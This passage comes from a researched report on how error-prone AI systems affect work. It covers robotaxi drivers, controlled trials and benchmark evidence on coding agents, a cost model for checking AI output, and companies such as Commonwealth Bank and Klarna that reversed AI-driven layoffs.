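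### Drivers' work and pay

There is little public evidence on how robotaxis have affected drivers' earnings. If a human driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California equal the work of roughly 4,500 full-time drivers. The number of jobs displaced could be much lower, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home.

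Employment figures may miss the effect of robotaxis on drivers. Most Uber and Lyft drivers are independent contractors, so nobody has to dismiss them when demand falls. They wait longer between passengers and earn less per hour, and some eventually stop driving. Total ride-hailing demand could also grow enough to hide the loss. Austin and Atlanta would be good places to study this, because passengers there book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also has data on its human drivers' earnings. Comparing these cities with similar ones before and after the robotaxis arrived could separate the robotaxis' effect from changes in fares or fuel prices.

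Robotaxis also create work, though often for different people. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security staff and professional drivers who test the technology. Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as remote assistants. But half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines, so a driver in Los Angeles can't count on getting one of those jobs.

### What 2027 could settle

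Sceptics should give rare situations less weight if Waymo comes close to its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 while remote-assistance stops fall well below 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That would mean the cars were learning to handle unusual situations faster than expansion exposed them to new ones. The evidence would be stronger if injury rates also stayed low through a snowy winter and on freeways, and if the school-bus incidents stopped.

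People who expect robotaxis to displace drivers quickly should expect it to take longer if the rate of stops stays flat, NHTSA finds the school-bus remedy inadequate, and Waymo again has to withdraw from roads it already serves. Drivers' hourly earnings are a more direct test of the effect on jobs. If earnings held up in Austin and Atlanta as robotaxis took a large share of rides, even a successful driverless service would have displaced less work than its ride count suggests.

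## How far coding agents program without human help

A programmer can throw away a coding agent's bad work before anyone uses it, whereas a robotaxi makes its mistakes on the road. This makes programming one of the easiest jobs to do with an unreliable system, and at some companies agents now write most of the code. Even there, agents don't necessarily do most of the programming, because people still have to decide what the code should do and whether it is good enough to keep.

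### From request to merged change

Suppose an online shop charges customers in Northern Ireland the overseas delivery rate, and a programmer asks an agent to fix this. The work usually has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Describe the fault and the correct price | Person |
| Diagnosis | Search the code, read the relevant files, reproduce the fault | Agent |
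| Change | Edit the code, run the tests, edit again until they pass | Agent |
| Proposal | Open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project's shared code | Agent |
| Review | Read the change, then ask for corrections or make them | Person, sometimes helped by a second agent |
| Merge | Add the change to the project | Usually a person |

Agents have become better at the middle stages. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that on the benchmark, Fable 5 went through 3.8 rounds of editing, compared with 6.0 for Opus 4.8, and did more of its testing along the way. Agents can also work alone for longer. In Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier*, Alberti of Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, says that before Fable an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour".

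Of the steps in a programming task, writing the request takes the least typing but a good deal of the judgment. An agent told to correct a shop's delivery price may do only that, while an employee who knew the business would probably also ask whether to refund the customers overcharged since March.

Review is often lighter than the table suggests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from users of Claude Code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 95% of cases the person who opened the pull request also merged it, and in 90% no other account had approved it. The median pull request waited less than half an hour. So one person often writes the request, checks the result and accepts it, and nobody else would notice a misunderstanding. These were public projects, and companies with formal review rules may be stricter.

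Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers that Anthropic published in December 2025. More than half said they could fully hand off only 0–20% of their work, and respondents mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm. Models have improved a lot since then.

### The controlled trials

In METR's first trial of AI programming tools, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. People still cite the trial, though the tools have changed too much since then for the slowdown to describe current agents. The developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of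 how much AI speeds them up.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR again allowed or forbade AI at random. In February METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

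METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

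A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show a saving of just 10%. One participant admitted to holding back tasks that take two hours with AI and 20 by hand.

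METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured high speed-ups, so the figure is more a test of how much the selection could matter than a best guess.

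In November METR tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

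That is a large gain for four months of progress, but it comes from a single task, so we can't tell how much the gain varies between tasks. A script's running time is also easy to measure, and AI does best at work with easily measured results. And a ratio of times can exaggerate the difference in results. If the last few hours of work usually make the script only slightly faster, two groups could finish with nearly equal scripts even though one reached that speed much sooner. METR calls the study a pilot and published it as a note, a format that gets less review than its main research.

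The trials suggest that AI made programmers modestly faster by late 2025 and faster still in 2026, perhaps much faster on some tasks. They do not yet give a reliable figure for the speed-up from current agents on ordinary work.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Many claims about coding agents rest on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs the tests that failed before the original fix, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, to check that the change hasn't broken anything they cover.

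Tests can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, have flaws. Some tests are too strict because the original programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI points out that such tests may reject a good solution that works differently.

Code that nobody would want can also pass tests. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

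The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree about what is good enough, METR scaled the AI results so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons: some code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, some broke parts of the program that the tests didn't cover, and some either didn't fix the problem or fixed it but introduced new bugs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

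The finding is weaker evidence about today's agents than people sometimes suppose. The study included no models from 2026, and each model had one attempt without seeing the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, the original human changes averaged only about 17 lines, and a reviewer has more to object to in a 500-line change.

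The gap between the maintainers' acceptance rate and the automatic scores is well established, but it isn't clear that the gap is growing, which would matter more for forecasts. The acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

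### Whether a better model gets more work merged

Hua used a government suspension of Fable 5 to test whether benchmark gains carry over to real projects. The United States restricted access to the model on 12 June 2026, and its users had to work with other models for 19 days. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same family. Hua followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who never used Fable 5.

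The share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available, but the difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The merge rate also showed no clear change after five ordinary model upgrades (−0.9 points, interval −1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, but the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

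This looks hard to reconcile with METR's speed-up of 1.8. Part of the explanation is that merge rates had almost no room to rise, since developers already merged about 95% of their pull requests before the upgrades, and 84% of developers merged all of theirs. But the number of pull requests merged per week has no such limit, and it barely changed either.

Hua's explanation is that developers give agents tasks the older model could already do. METR's participants had to spend their hours on one difficult problem where a better model could keep finding improvements. Developers on GitHub could choose their tasks, and they didn't noticeably choose harder ones after an upgrade. Both results can therefore be right, and together they suggest that new abilities will replace little work until people change what they delegate. One or two weeks after an upgrade may be too soon to see that change. Hua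 could also study only the roughly 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that name their model.

Real requests also differ from benchmark tasks. Bug fixes and new features make up about 94% of SWE-Bench Pro but about 45% of the agent sessions that JetBrains Research analysed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). The other sessions involved questions, planning, review and tidying up existing code. Pipeline Mag, whose articles are written by AI, warns that the exact split may apply only to longer sessions.

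Starting to use an agent seems to matter more than upgrading one. Pipeline Mag also describes a study of Microsoft's rollout of coding agents in early 2026, in which adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted over four months. Merged pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, since one can correct a single word or add a new payment system. If they were a perfect measure, a company that wanted no additional software could manage with about a fifth fewer programmers. Even so, the 24% gain is a more realistic starting point for estimating the effect on jobs than the multiples people infer from benchmark charts.

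### Rewriting whole programs

The most impressive feats of coding agents in 2026 were rewrites of existing programs. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, described one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, while one engineer supervised. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so the project also advertised Anthropic's product.

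Reading 535,000 lines at one line a second would take almost 150 hours, or more than 13 hours a day for 11 days. If the new version was about as long as the old one, one engineer can't have studied every line in that time and must have relied mainly on automatic checks.

In a larger and slower rewrite, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, as Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

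Converting an existing program to another language is much easier than designing a new one, because the old program already defines what the new version should do. If an agent isn't sure whether a blank password should cause an error, it can run the old program and see. Engineers can give both versions thousands of identical inputs and compare the results. They can also run the old program's tests on the new version. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many kinds of memory error that Zig's would allow. The old program is also already divided into parts, so several agents can convert different parts at once.

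When a team builds a new product, nobody can check an agent's output against a correct answer, because the team is still arguing about what that answer is. Rewrites of existing software are therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out huge verifiable tasks with little human labour, but weak evidence that they can decide what to build.

Even when an agent rewrites existing software, tests may miss some errors. Suppose the old shop software rounded half cents up, no test covered this, and an accountant's spreadsheet depended on it. An agent that rounded half cents to the nearest even cent would pass every test and still leave the accounts slightly wrong. Alberti describes a milder case at Cognition, where an earlier Opus model technically completed a database migration but introduced a series of subtle bugs.

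The effect on jobs is smaller than the saving in labour. If GitHub's rewrite would otherwise have taken a team of five 18 months, AI saved most of 90 person-months of work. But firms often put off such projects for years because they cost too much, so AI is often doing work that nobody would have been hired to do. The risk is greater for consultancies that depend on converting old systems for banks and governments, because those clients need the work done with or without AI.

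### Lines of code and decisions

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the same filing.

The share of code an agent writes doesn't measure its share of the work. Suppose an engineer decides that the company should store all times in one time zone, and Claude edits 900 lines in 60 files to do it. Claude wrote all the code, but the engineer made the only important decision. The agent's share can also rise without people writing any less. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week and an agent adds 9,000, the agent's share goes from zero to 90%. At Anthropic, a human-written tenth of 45 times the 2024 output per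 engineer would be four and a half times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Anthropic's engineers do write less code themselves than they used to and spend more time directing and reviewing, but the 90% figure alone does not establish this.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development in August. Claude could have been writing nearly all the code while people still chose the direction of about three-quarters of the work.

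Economists have a way to estimate what so much extra code is worth. Earlier in the year Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July METR (2026) published a note by Thomas Kwa, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, which models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

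*U* is how many times more productive the researcher becomes, *β* is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. *σ* measures how easily extra code can make up for other work. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula reduces to *g*^*β*. In that case, a researcher who used to spend a third of the time coding, and now codes eight times as fast, is twice as productive, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The same speedup makes a researcher who spent half the time coding about 2.8 times as productive.

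If extra code cannot replace any other work, *σ* is zero. The researcher who spent a third of the time coding then gains at most a factor of 1.5, however fast AI writes, which is the limit Narayanan arrived at for software teams. So part of the disagreement is about *σ*. Code can't replace a meeting in which a customer explains what went wrong, but a researcher who can't decide which of five experiments to run might now run all five, in which case extra code replaces some thinking.

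METR's estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is a rough check. METR based it on an 11-week inspection that included interviews with about 15 employees, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.

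Model progress also depends on computing power and ideas, so this isn't a direct measure of programmers' productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses redactions that prevent outsiders from fully checking it. Still, a doubling is well short of 45 times, and far closer to what one would expect if much of the extra code added little.

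Some of the extra code may be useful without being urgent, such as a chart nobody would have asked for if it had taken a day. A team that makes ten charts in the time it used to take to make two is working five times as fast, but if it only needed three, its work isn't five times as valuable. In a May survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed of their work and about its value to them, their team or their managers.

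### Defects, security and maintenance

Code that passes its tests and gets merged can still cost the company money a year later, but the best evidence from 2026 covers only the first weeks after a change. That evidence shows no clear improvement from newer models. After the five upgrades that Hua studied, the share of pull requests with a failed automatic check rose by 0.3 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +2.0). Access to Fable 5 did not measurably affect how often developers reversed a merged change within 30 days.

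Reversals are a poor measure of defects, though. A developer who finds a bug usually writes another change to repair it, and repairs look the same as ordinary work in Hua's data. Developers may have even less reason to reverse changes now that agents make repairs so easy.

Evidence on security is thinner still. A test that checks whether the shop's delivery page shows the right price will pass even if a thief could use the page to read other customers' addresses. Hua's merge rates count a merged change with such a flaw as a success. METR's maintainers could reject a change for bad code or missing functions, but METR did not ask them for a separate judgment on security. Neither study can show whether AI-written code is more or less secure than code written by people. The light review on GitHub is concerning because a second reader is one of the few defences against a flaw that no test covers.

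Maintenance depends on whether the next programmer or agent can understand the code. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, tests whether models use the functions the toolkit already provides. Fable 5.1 used the intended function unprompted in 26 of 63 runs, or 41%. Earlier models did so in 8% to 35% of runs. In eight runs, Fable 5.1 wrote its own replacement instead.

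A homemade replacement may work perfectly when it is merged. But when the Rails developers later fix a fault in the official function, the shop's copy keeps the fault until somebody who knows the copy exists fixes it too. The benchmark is good evidence that models are getting better at finding the standard solution but still often miss it. It doesn't measure how much the extra maintenance costs.

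Firms also take on a new kind of dependence when one supplier's agent writes most of their code. From 16 to 20 April 2026, a quality problem in Claude Code affected people using two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Colleagues can usually cover for a programmer who has a bad week, but a fault in a shared agent affects every team that relies on it at once, much as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's whole local fleet.

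Pipeline Mag mentions a Harvard study of 718 firms that found more output from agents but no more finished work. If that holds up, review has become the bottleneck, and firms will either hire people to check code or check it less carefully. Agents could remove the bottleneck if they became good reviewers, but given the problems with the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, that may not happen soon.

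### The next results to watch

A repeat of METR's maintainer review using late-2026 models could do a lot to change sceptics' minds, if the code changes ran to hundreds of lines and the agents could respond to reviewers' comments. If maintainers accepted the AI's work as often as people's, and it had no more bugs or security holes a year later, it would be hard to argue that companies need programmers to check every change. Sceptics could still say that people decide what to build. They should drop that argument too if product teams began giving agents customer complaints instead of specifications and shipped the results with few corrections.

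The prediction that AI will soon displace programmers depends on the gains in METR's pilot also appearing in ordinary projects. People who hold it should become less confident if, by late 2027, developers with much stronger models still merge only a few per cent more work each week, or if the speed-up disappears on tasks whose results can't be measured by time. Hiring of young programmers would be a more direct test of displacement, but not of whether agents were good enough to do the work.

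## When a system that makes mistakes can still replace workers

A firm can save money with an agent that fails a third of the time if attempts are cheap and people can spot the failures quickly. Whether it saves money depends on five numbers, and benchmark results usually include only the success rate.

### A cost test for trying AI first

Suppose a firm gives every task to an agent and pays a person to check the result. If the checker finds a failure, a person redoes the whole task. Trying the AI first pays when:

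attempt cost + checking cost + expected loss from missed errors < success rate × human cost

- The attempt cost is what the firm pays to run the agent, including any retries.
- The checking cost is the pay for the time someone spends deciding whether to accept the result.
- The expected loss from missed errors is the chance that an error gets past the checker, multiplied by the damage it does.
- The success rate is the share of results the checker accepts. It includes the few with missed errors, because nobody redoes those.
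- The human cost is what the firm would pay a person to do the task from the start.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it. An attempt by the agent costs $10 and a check costs $20. The checker accepts 65% of the results, but misses an error that costs $500 in 2% of all tasks, an expected loss of $10 per task. The firm's costs average $40 per task and it avoids $65 of human work, so it saves $25.

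The cost of human work falls from $100 per task to $55, with $20 for checking and $35 for redoing failures. If demand stays constant, the firm needs 45% less human work, even though a person still checks every result and the agent fails more than a third of the time.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Saving per task | Fall in human work if the firm uses AI |
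|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | 45% |
| A check costs $5 | $40 | 60% |
| A check costs $50 | −$5 | AI doesn't pay |
| An attempt costs $1 | $34 | 45% |
| The checker accepts 85% | $45 | 65% |
| A missed error costs $5,000 | −$65 | AI doesn't pay |

When errors are expensive, better checking can sometimes restore the saving from automation. If each missed error cost $5,000 and a $40 check reduced missed errors from 2% to 0.2% of tasks, the firm would save about $3 per task. Human work would fall by only 23%, because people would spend twice as long checking and would redo the extra failures they caught.

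*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, applied a similar formula to professional tasks. It estimated that a task cost $361 on average when an expert did it, and that having an expert review a model's work cost $86. At those prices, using a model saves money only if its work is acceptable more than about 24% of the time. GPT-4o, which beat the human expert on 12.5% of tasks, would have raised costs, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut them by about 15%.

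Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, 474 times cheaper than the expert. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared once people had to review its work and redo the failures. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. But it also leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, which makes AI look worse by comparison.

### The test on freelance projects

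Projects on the Remote Labor Index cost $632.60 on average, and Fable 5 passed 15.8% of them in July 2026. A client could therefore spend at most about $100 per project (15.8% of $632.60) on attempts, checks and missed errors without losing money. At $150 per attempt, the client would lose about $50 per project before paying anyone to check the work.

However, $150 was a cap, which the Center for AI Safety set so that Fable 5 would finish most projects without reaching it. If the average attempt cost $60, for example, the client would have $40 left for checking. The freelancers earned about $22 an hour on average, so $40 would pay for less than two hours of checking on work that takes a person 29 hours. An AI attempt is harder to justify on cheaper projects. Half of all the projects cost $200 or less, and a 15.8% chance of avoiding a $200 bill is worth about $32.

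The result changes if the client can tell in advance which projects will succeed. If an attempt costs $150 and checking costs $50, an average-priced project breaks even at a success rate of about 32%. A client who gave agents only the kinds of work they do well, such as sound effects or logos in the early tests, might get a success rate above 32% even if the average across all projects stayed far below it.

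Newer models may make this selection unnecessary. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the index in November, compared with about 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. At 41.3%, an attempt on an average project is worth about $261. Even if every attempt cost the old cap of $150, the client would have $111 left for checking and missed errors. A larger budget per attempt could use up that difference, so the score alone does not establish a saving. Still, forecasts of near-term displacement require jumps of this kind, and this one came only four months after Fable 5's result.

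### Falling prices and expensive attempts

With this release, Anthropic cut the price of its top model to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But a model that uses more tokens can cost more per task even when each token is cheaper. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Fable 5.2 produced almost four times as much text as the median model. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026).

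If a person can do a task for $20, using an AI system that costs more than $20 per attempt would lose money even if every attempt succeeded. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Firms will use cheaper models for such work, and those models fail more often.

Robots are an extreme example of systems that can do work but cost too much to replace workers. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. An office agent needs no arms or motors, so checking its work is usually a larger part of its cost.

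### What checking costs

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a person would have to review to leave errors in no more than 1% of it. The paper covered six kinds of financial paperwork, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling accounts.

When a tool gave only its answers, the reviewer had to check all of them, because the reviewer could not tell which were more likely to be wrong. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer could skip the most confident answers and check the other 49%. This kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. When the tool also checked its own work, the share to review fell to 44%, but the tool took more than twice as long as when it gave only answers, and errors stayed within the limit in only 16 tests.

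In the $100 example, checking half the results instead of all of them would save another $10 per task if it let no more errors through. Ahuja's sample was small, and most of its documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so the burden at a bank would probably be higher.

The type of work mattered too. The tools extracted fund terms almost perfectly, and a reviewer can confirm a management fee in seconds by reading the sentence the tool cites. They got only about 80% of the reconciliation answers right, and checking a reconciliation may mean adding up the transactions again. Ahuja concludes that AI can save money even when people review all its output if checking an answer is much cheaper than producing it, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

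Thorough checking also takes more effort than a quick look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how deeply to check. Obvious errors are easy to find, but finding subtle ones may require redoing a calculation or consulting a specialist. As agents improve, there are fewer errors to find but a larger share of them are subtle, so the total effort of checking could rise or fall.

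Some mistakes take years to appear. A customer will notice a wrong refund within days, but a flaw in a pension plan may stay hidden until people retire. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of verifying a task from the cost of automating it. In its model, people can check more work when feedback is faster or when they have experience that helps them judge results. Liability and insurance rules also affect how much checking a firm can afford, which gives governments some influence over how quickly AI takes over high-stakes work.

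### When cheaper work creates more work

Human work falls by 45% only if customers buy the same amount as before. But the firm's cost per task has fallen from $100 to $75, and competition may force it to lower its price. If the price fell by the full 25% and customers bought a third more, their total spending would stay the same and human work would still be 27% lower. Demand would have to grow by 82% for the firm to need as much human work as before.

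Demand for annual tax returns is unlikely to grow that much. Such growth is more plausible for rental contract reviews, because many tenants sign a lease without paying a lawyer to read it. If cheaper reviews doubled demand, law firms would need 10% more human work than before, even with AI making the first attempt at every lease.

Customers who don't buy more of the same service still have money left over, and spending it creates work elsewhere. This can support total employment without helping the people who lost their jobs, who may live far from the new jobs or lack the skills for them.

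### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why some kinds of automation are worse for workers than others. In their account, machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect), but cheaper production raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks for people can also offset some of the losses. "So-so" automation saves too little money for the productivity effect to make up for the displacement. Supermarket self-checkouts are an example, since customers do much of the cashier's work.

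An error-prone agent can easily fall into this category. If a missed error in the original example cost $1,650 instead of $500, the firm would save $2 per task instead of $25. The firm would still have a reason to use the agent, and human work per task would fall by 45%. But the price could fall by at most 2%, which would create almost no new demand to make up for the lost work.

Firms can also adopt an agent that makes society poorer, because customers often bear the cost of its errors. Suppose missed errors cost customers $60 per task in wasted time and wrong answers, and none of them complain or leave. The firm pays $65 for the attempt, the check and the redone work, which is $35 less than the $100 it would pay for a person to do the task. Including the customers' losses, the task costs $125, which is $25 more than when a person did it.

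Employers who accept worse work can also automate sooner. When experts looked again at the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated about 29% of its results as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but worse than the professional's. An employer satisfied with usable work could have accepted more than 80% of GPT-5's results instead of 39%, which would have raised the saving from about $54 to about $210 per task. The employer would still need to check for catastrophic results, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, which made up about 3% of the losing results.

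### Why junior staff may lose work first

Firms often give new employees small, well-defined, low-stakes tasks, which are also the easiest to hand to an agent. Senior colleagues usually check this work already, so giving it to an agent may add little checking.

In the $100 example, suppose it also costs $20 for a senior employee to check a junior's work. Having a junior do the task then costs $120. Trying the AI first costs $82, including the second check when a person redoes a failed task, so the saving rises from $25 to $38. Senior staff also do a larger share of the remaining human work, because they check the results and may have to take over difficult cases that the agent failed.

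A firm that stops hiring juniors may later run short of people who can check the system's work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a version of this problem mathematically. Under certain conditions, better routine checks lead a firm to invest less in its people's ability to find errors. Its expected costs fall, but it catches fewer errors if the routine checks break down.

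Partial automation can also make junior workers more valuable. Ahuja cites work by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI raised the output of less experienced workers the most. A firm might hire more beginners if an agent helped them do work that used to require years of experience. Quartz (2026) reported that IBM automated much of its human resources work and then announced plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026.

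### Firms that changed their minds

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI bot to handle simple requests. It reversed the decision within weeks because calls had increased, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

A bot can increase the number of calls staff answer if its failures make customers call more than once. Suppose it resolves 65 out of 100 requests, but each of the other 35 customers has to call three times before getting help. Staff would then answer 105 calls instead of 100. The cost test would greatly overrate this bot because it assumes that a person can fix each failure at the original price.

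Poor performance was one pressure on the bank, but IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* says the reversal also followed union pressure and a challenge at Australia's employment tribunal. It says the bank offered staff their original roles, other jobs or exit packages. A bank with no union might have kept the cuts and let customers wait.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on AI for customer service but was hiring people again by May 2025 (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Replacing workers did save money, according to Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* attributes the rehiring to a worse experience for customers. The savings therefore seem to have justified the replacement for Klarna at first, before the effect on customers began to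 matter to the company.

IBM's replacement of workers with AI has lasted longer. Its AskHR assistant handles 94% of employees' routine queries about things like pay statements and holiday requests, and IBM says AI has replaced hundreds of human resources roles. People handle the rest, including exceptions and ethical judgments. Employees can often see whether a holiday balance is right, so IBM spends very little on that part of the checking. IBM's total headcount grew despite the displacement in this department, according to IBISWorld, as the company moved resources into programming and sales.

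Salesforce is harder to classify. It cut 4,000 support jobs in favour of AI tools, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. By March 2026 it was among several technology companies that had added workers in redefined roles, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the numbers are undisclosed, so it is unclear how far the new jobs offset the cuts.

Surveys have the same weakness. EMARKETER reports that 32% of American hiring managers had eliminated a role mainly because of AI and later hired for the same or a similar position. This is evidence that managers often cut too early, but it doesn't show how many other roles they eliminated for good. In February, the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts would rehire for similar functions by 2027, under different job titles. It also said the wider economy had influenced most of the recent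 cuts.

Even if Gartner is right that half the companies will rehire, the other half would not, and those that do may bring back only a few people. In a survey of 321 customer-service leaders that Gartner (2026) published in April, 31% had made or were still planning AI-related layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. The reversals are good evidence that firms misjudge what agents can do and that workers can lose their jobs as a result. They are weaker evidence that service jobs are safe, since firms can try again with better models.

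### Where errors protect jobs

In the $100 example, people check every result, and human work still falls by almost half. Sceptics who argue that brittleness will protect an occupation therefore need to show that checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or that the errors checkers miss are very expensive. Both are plausible for a structural engineer assessing a damaged bridge, but neither is plausible for a clerk copying invoice numbers into a database.

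Rising success rates alone don't show that displacement will come soon. If a missed error costs $5,000 and occurs in 2% of tasks, the expected loss is $100 per task. The attempt and the check add $30, so the agent costs $130 per task, compared with $100 for a human, even if the checker accepts every result. To save money, the firm would need the agent to make fewer errors or the checker to catch more of them.

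Waymo's cars request help when they are unsure, so one remote worker on duty can support about 43 vehicles. An AI agent doing office work could reduce checking in the same way if it reliably flagged its own doubtful results. It would then threaten more jobs than an equally accurate agent whose every answer had to be checked.

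## What employment data show so far

Economists have found falling employment in a few of the occupations where AI can do much of the work, as would be expected if firms were replacing people with AI that still makes mistakes. Call centres employ fewer people than in 2023, and large American firms have cut back on hiring young people for jobs that AI could partly do. Total employment has not fallen, and it is unclear how much of the drop among young people is due to AI.

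### How economists look for displacement

Official statistics don't count the jobs that AI has eliminated. Economists instead score each occupation by its exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or already helps with, and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the more exposed occupations.

The most detailed American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026). One of its measures of exposure to AI uses ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far language models could take over each task in the US government's occupational database. Another uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people ask Claude to do and separates requests to do a task from requests for help with it.

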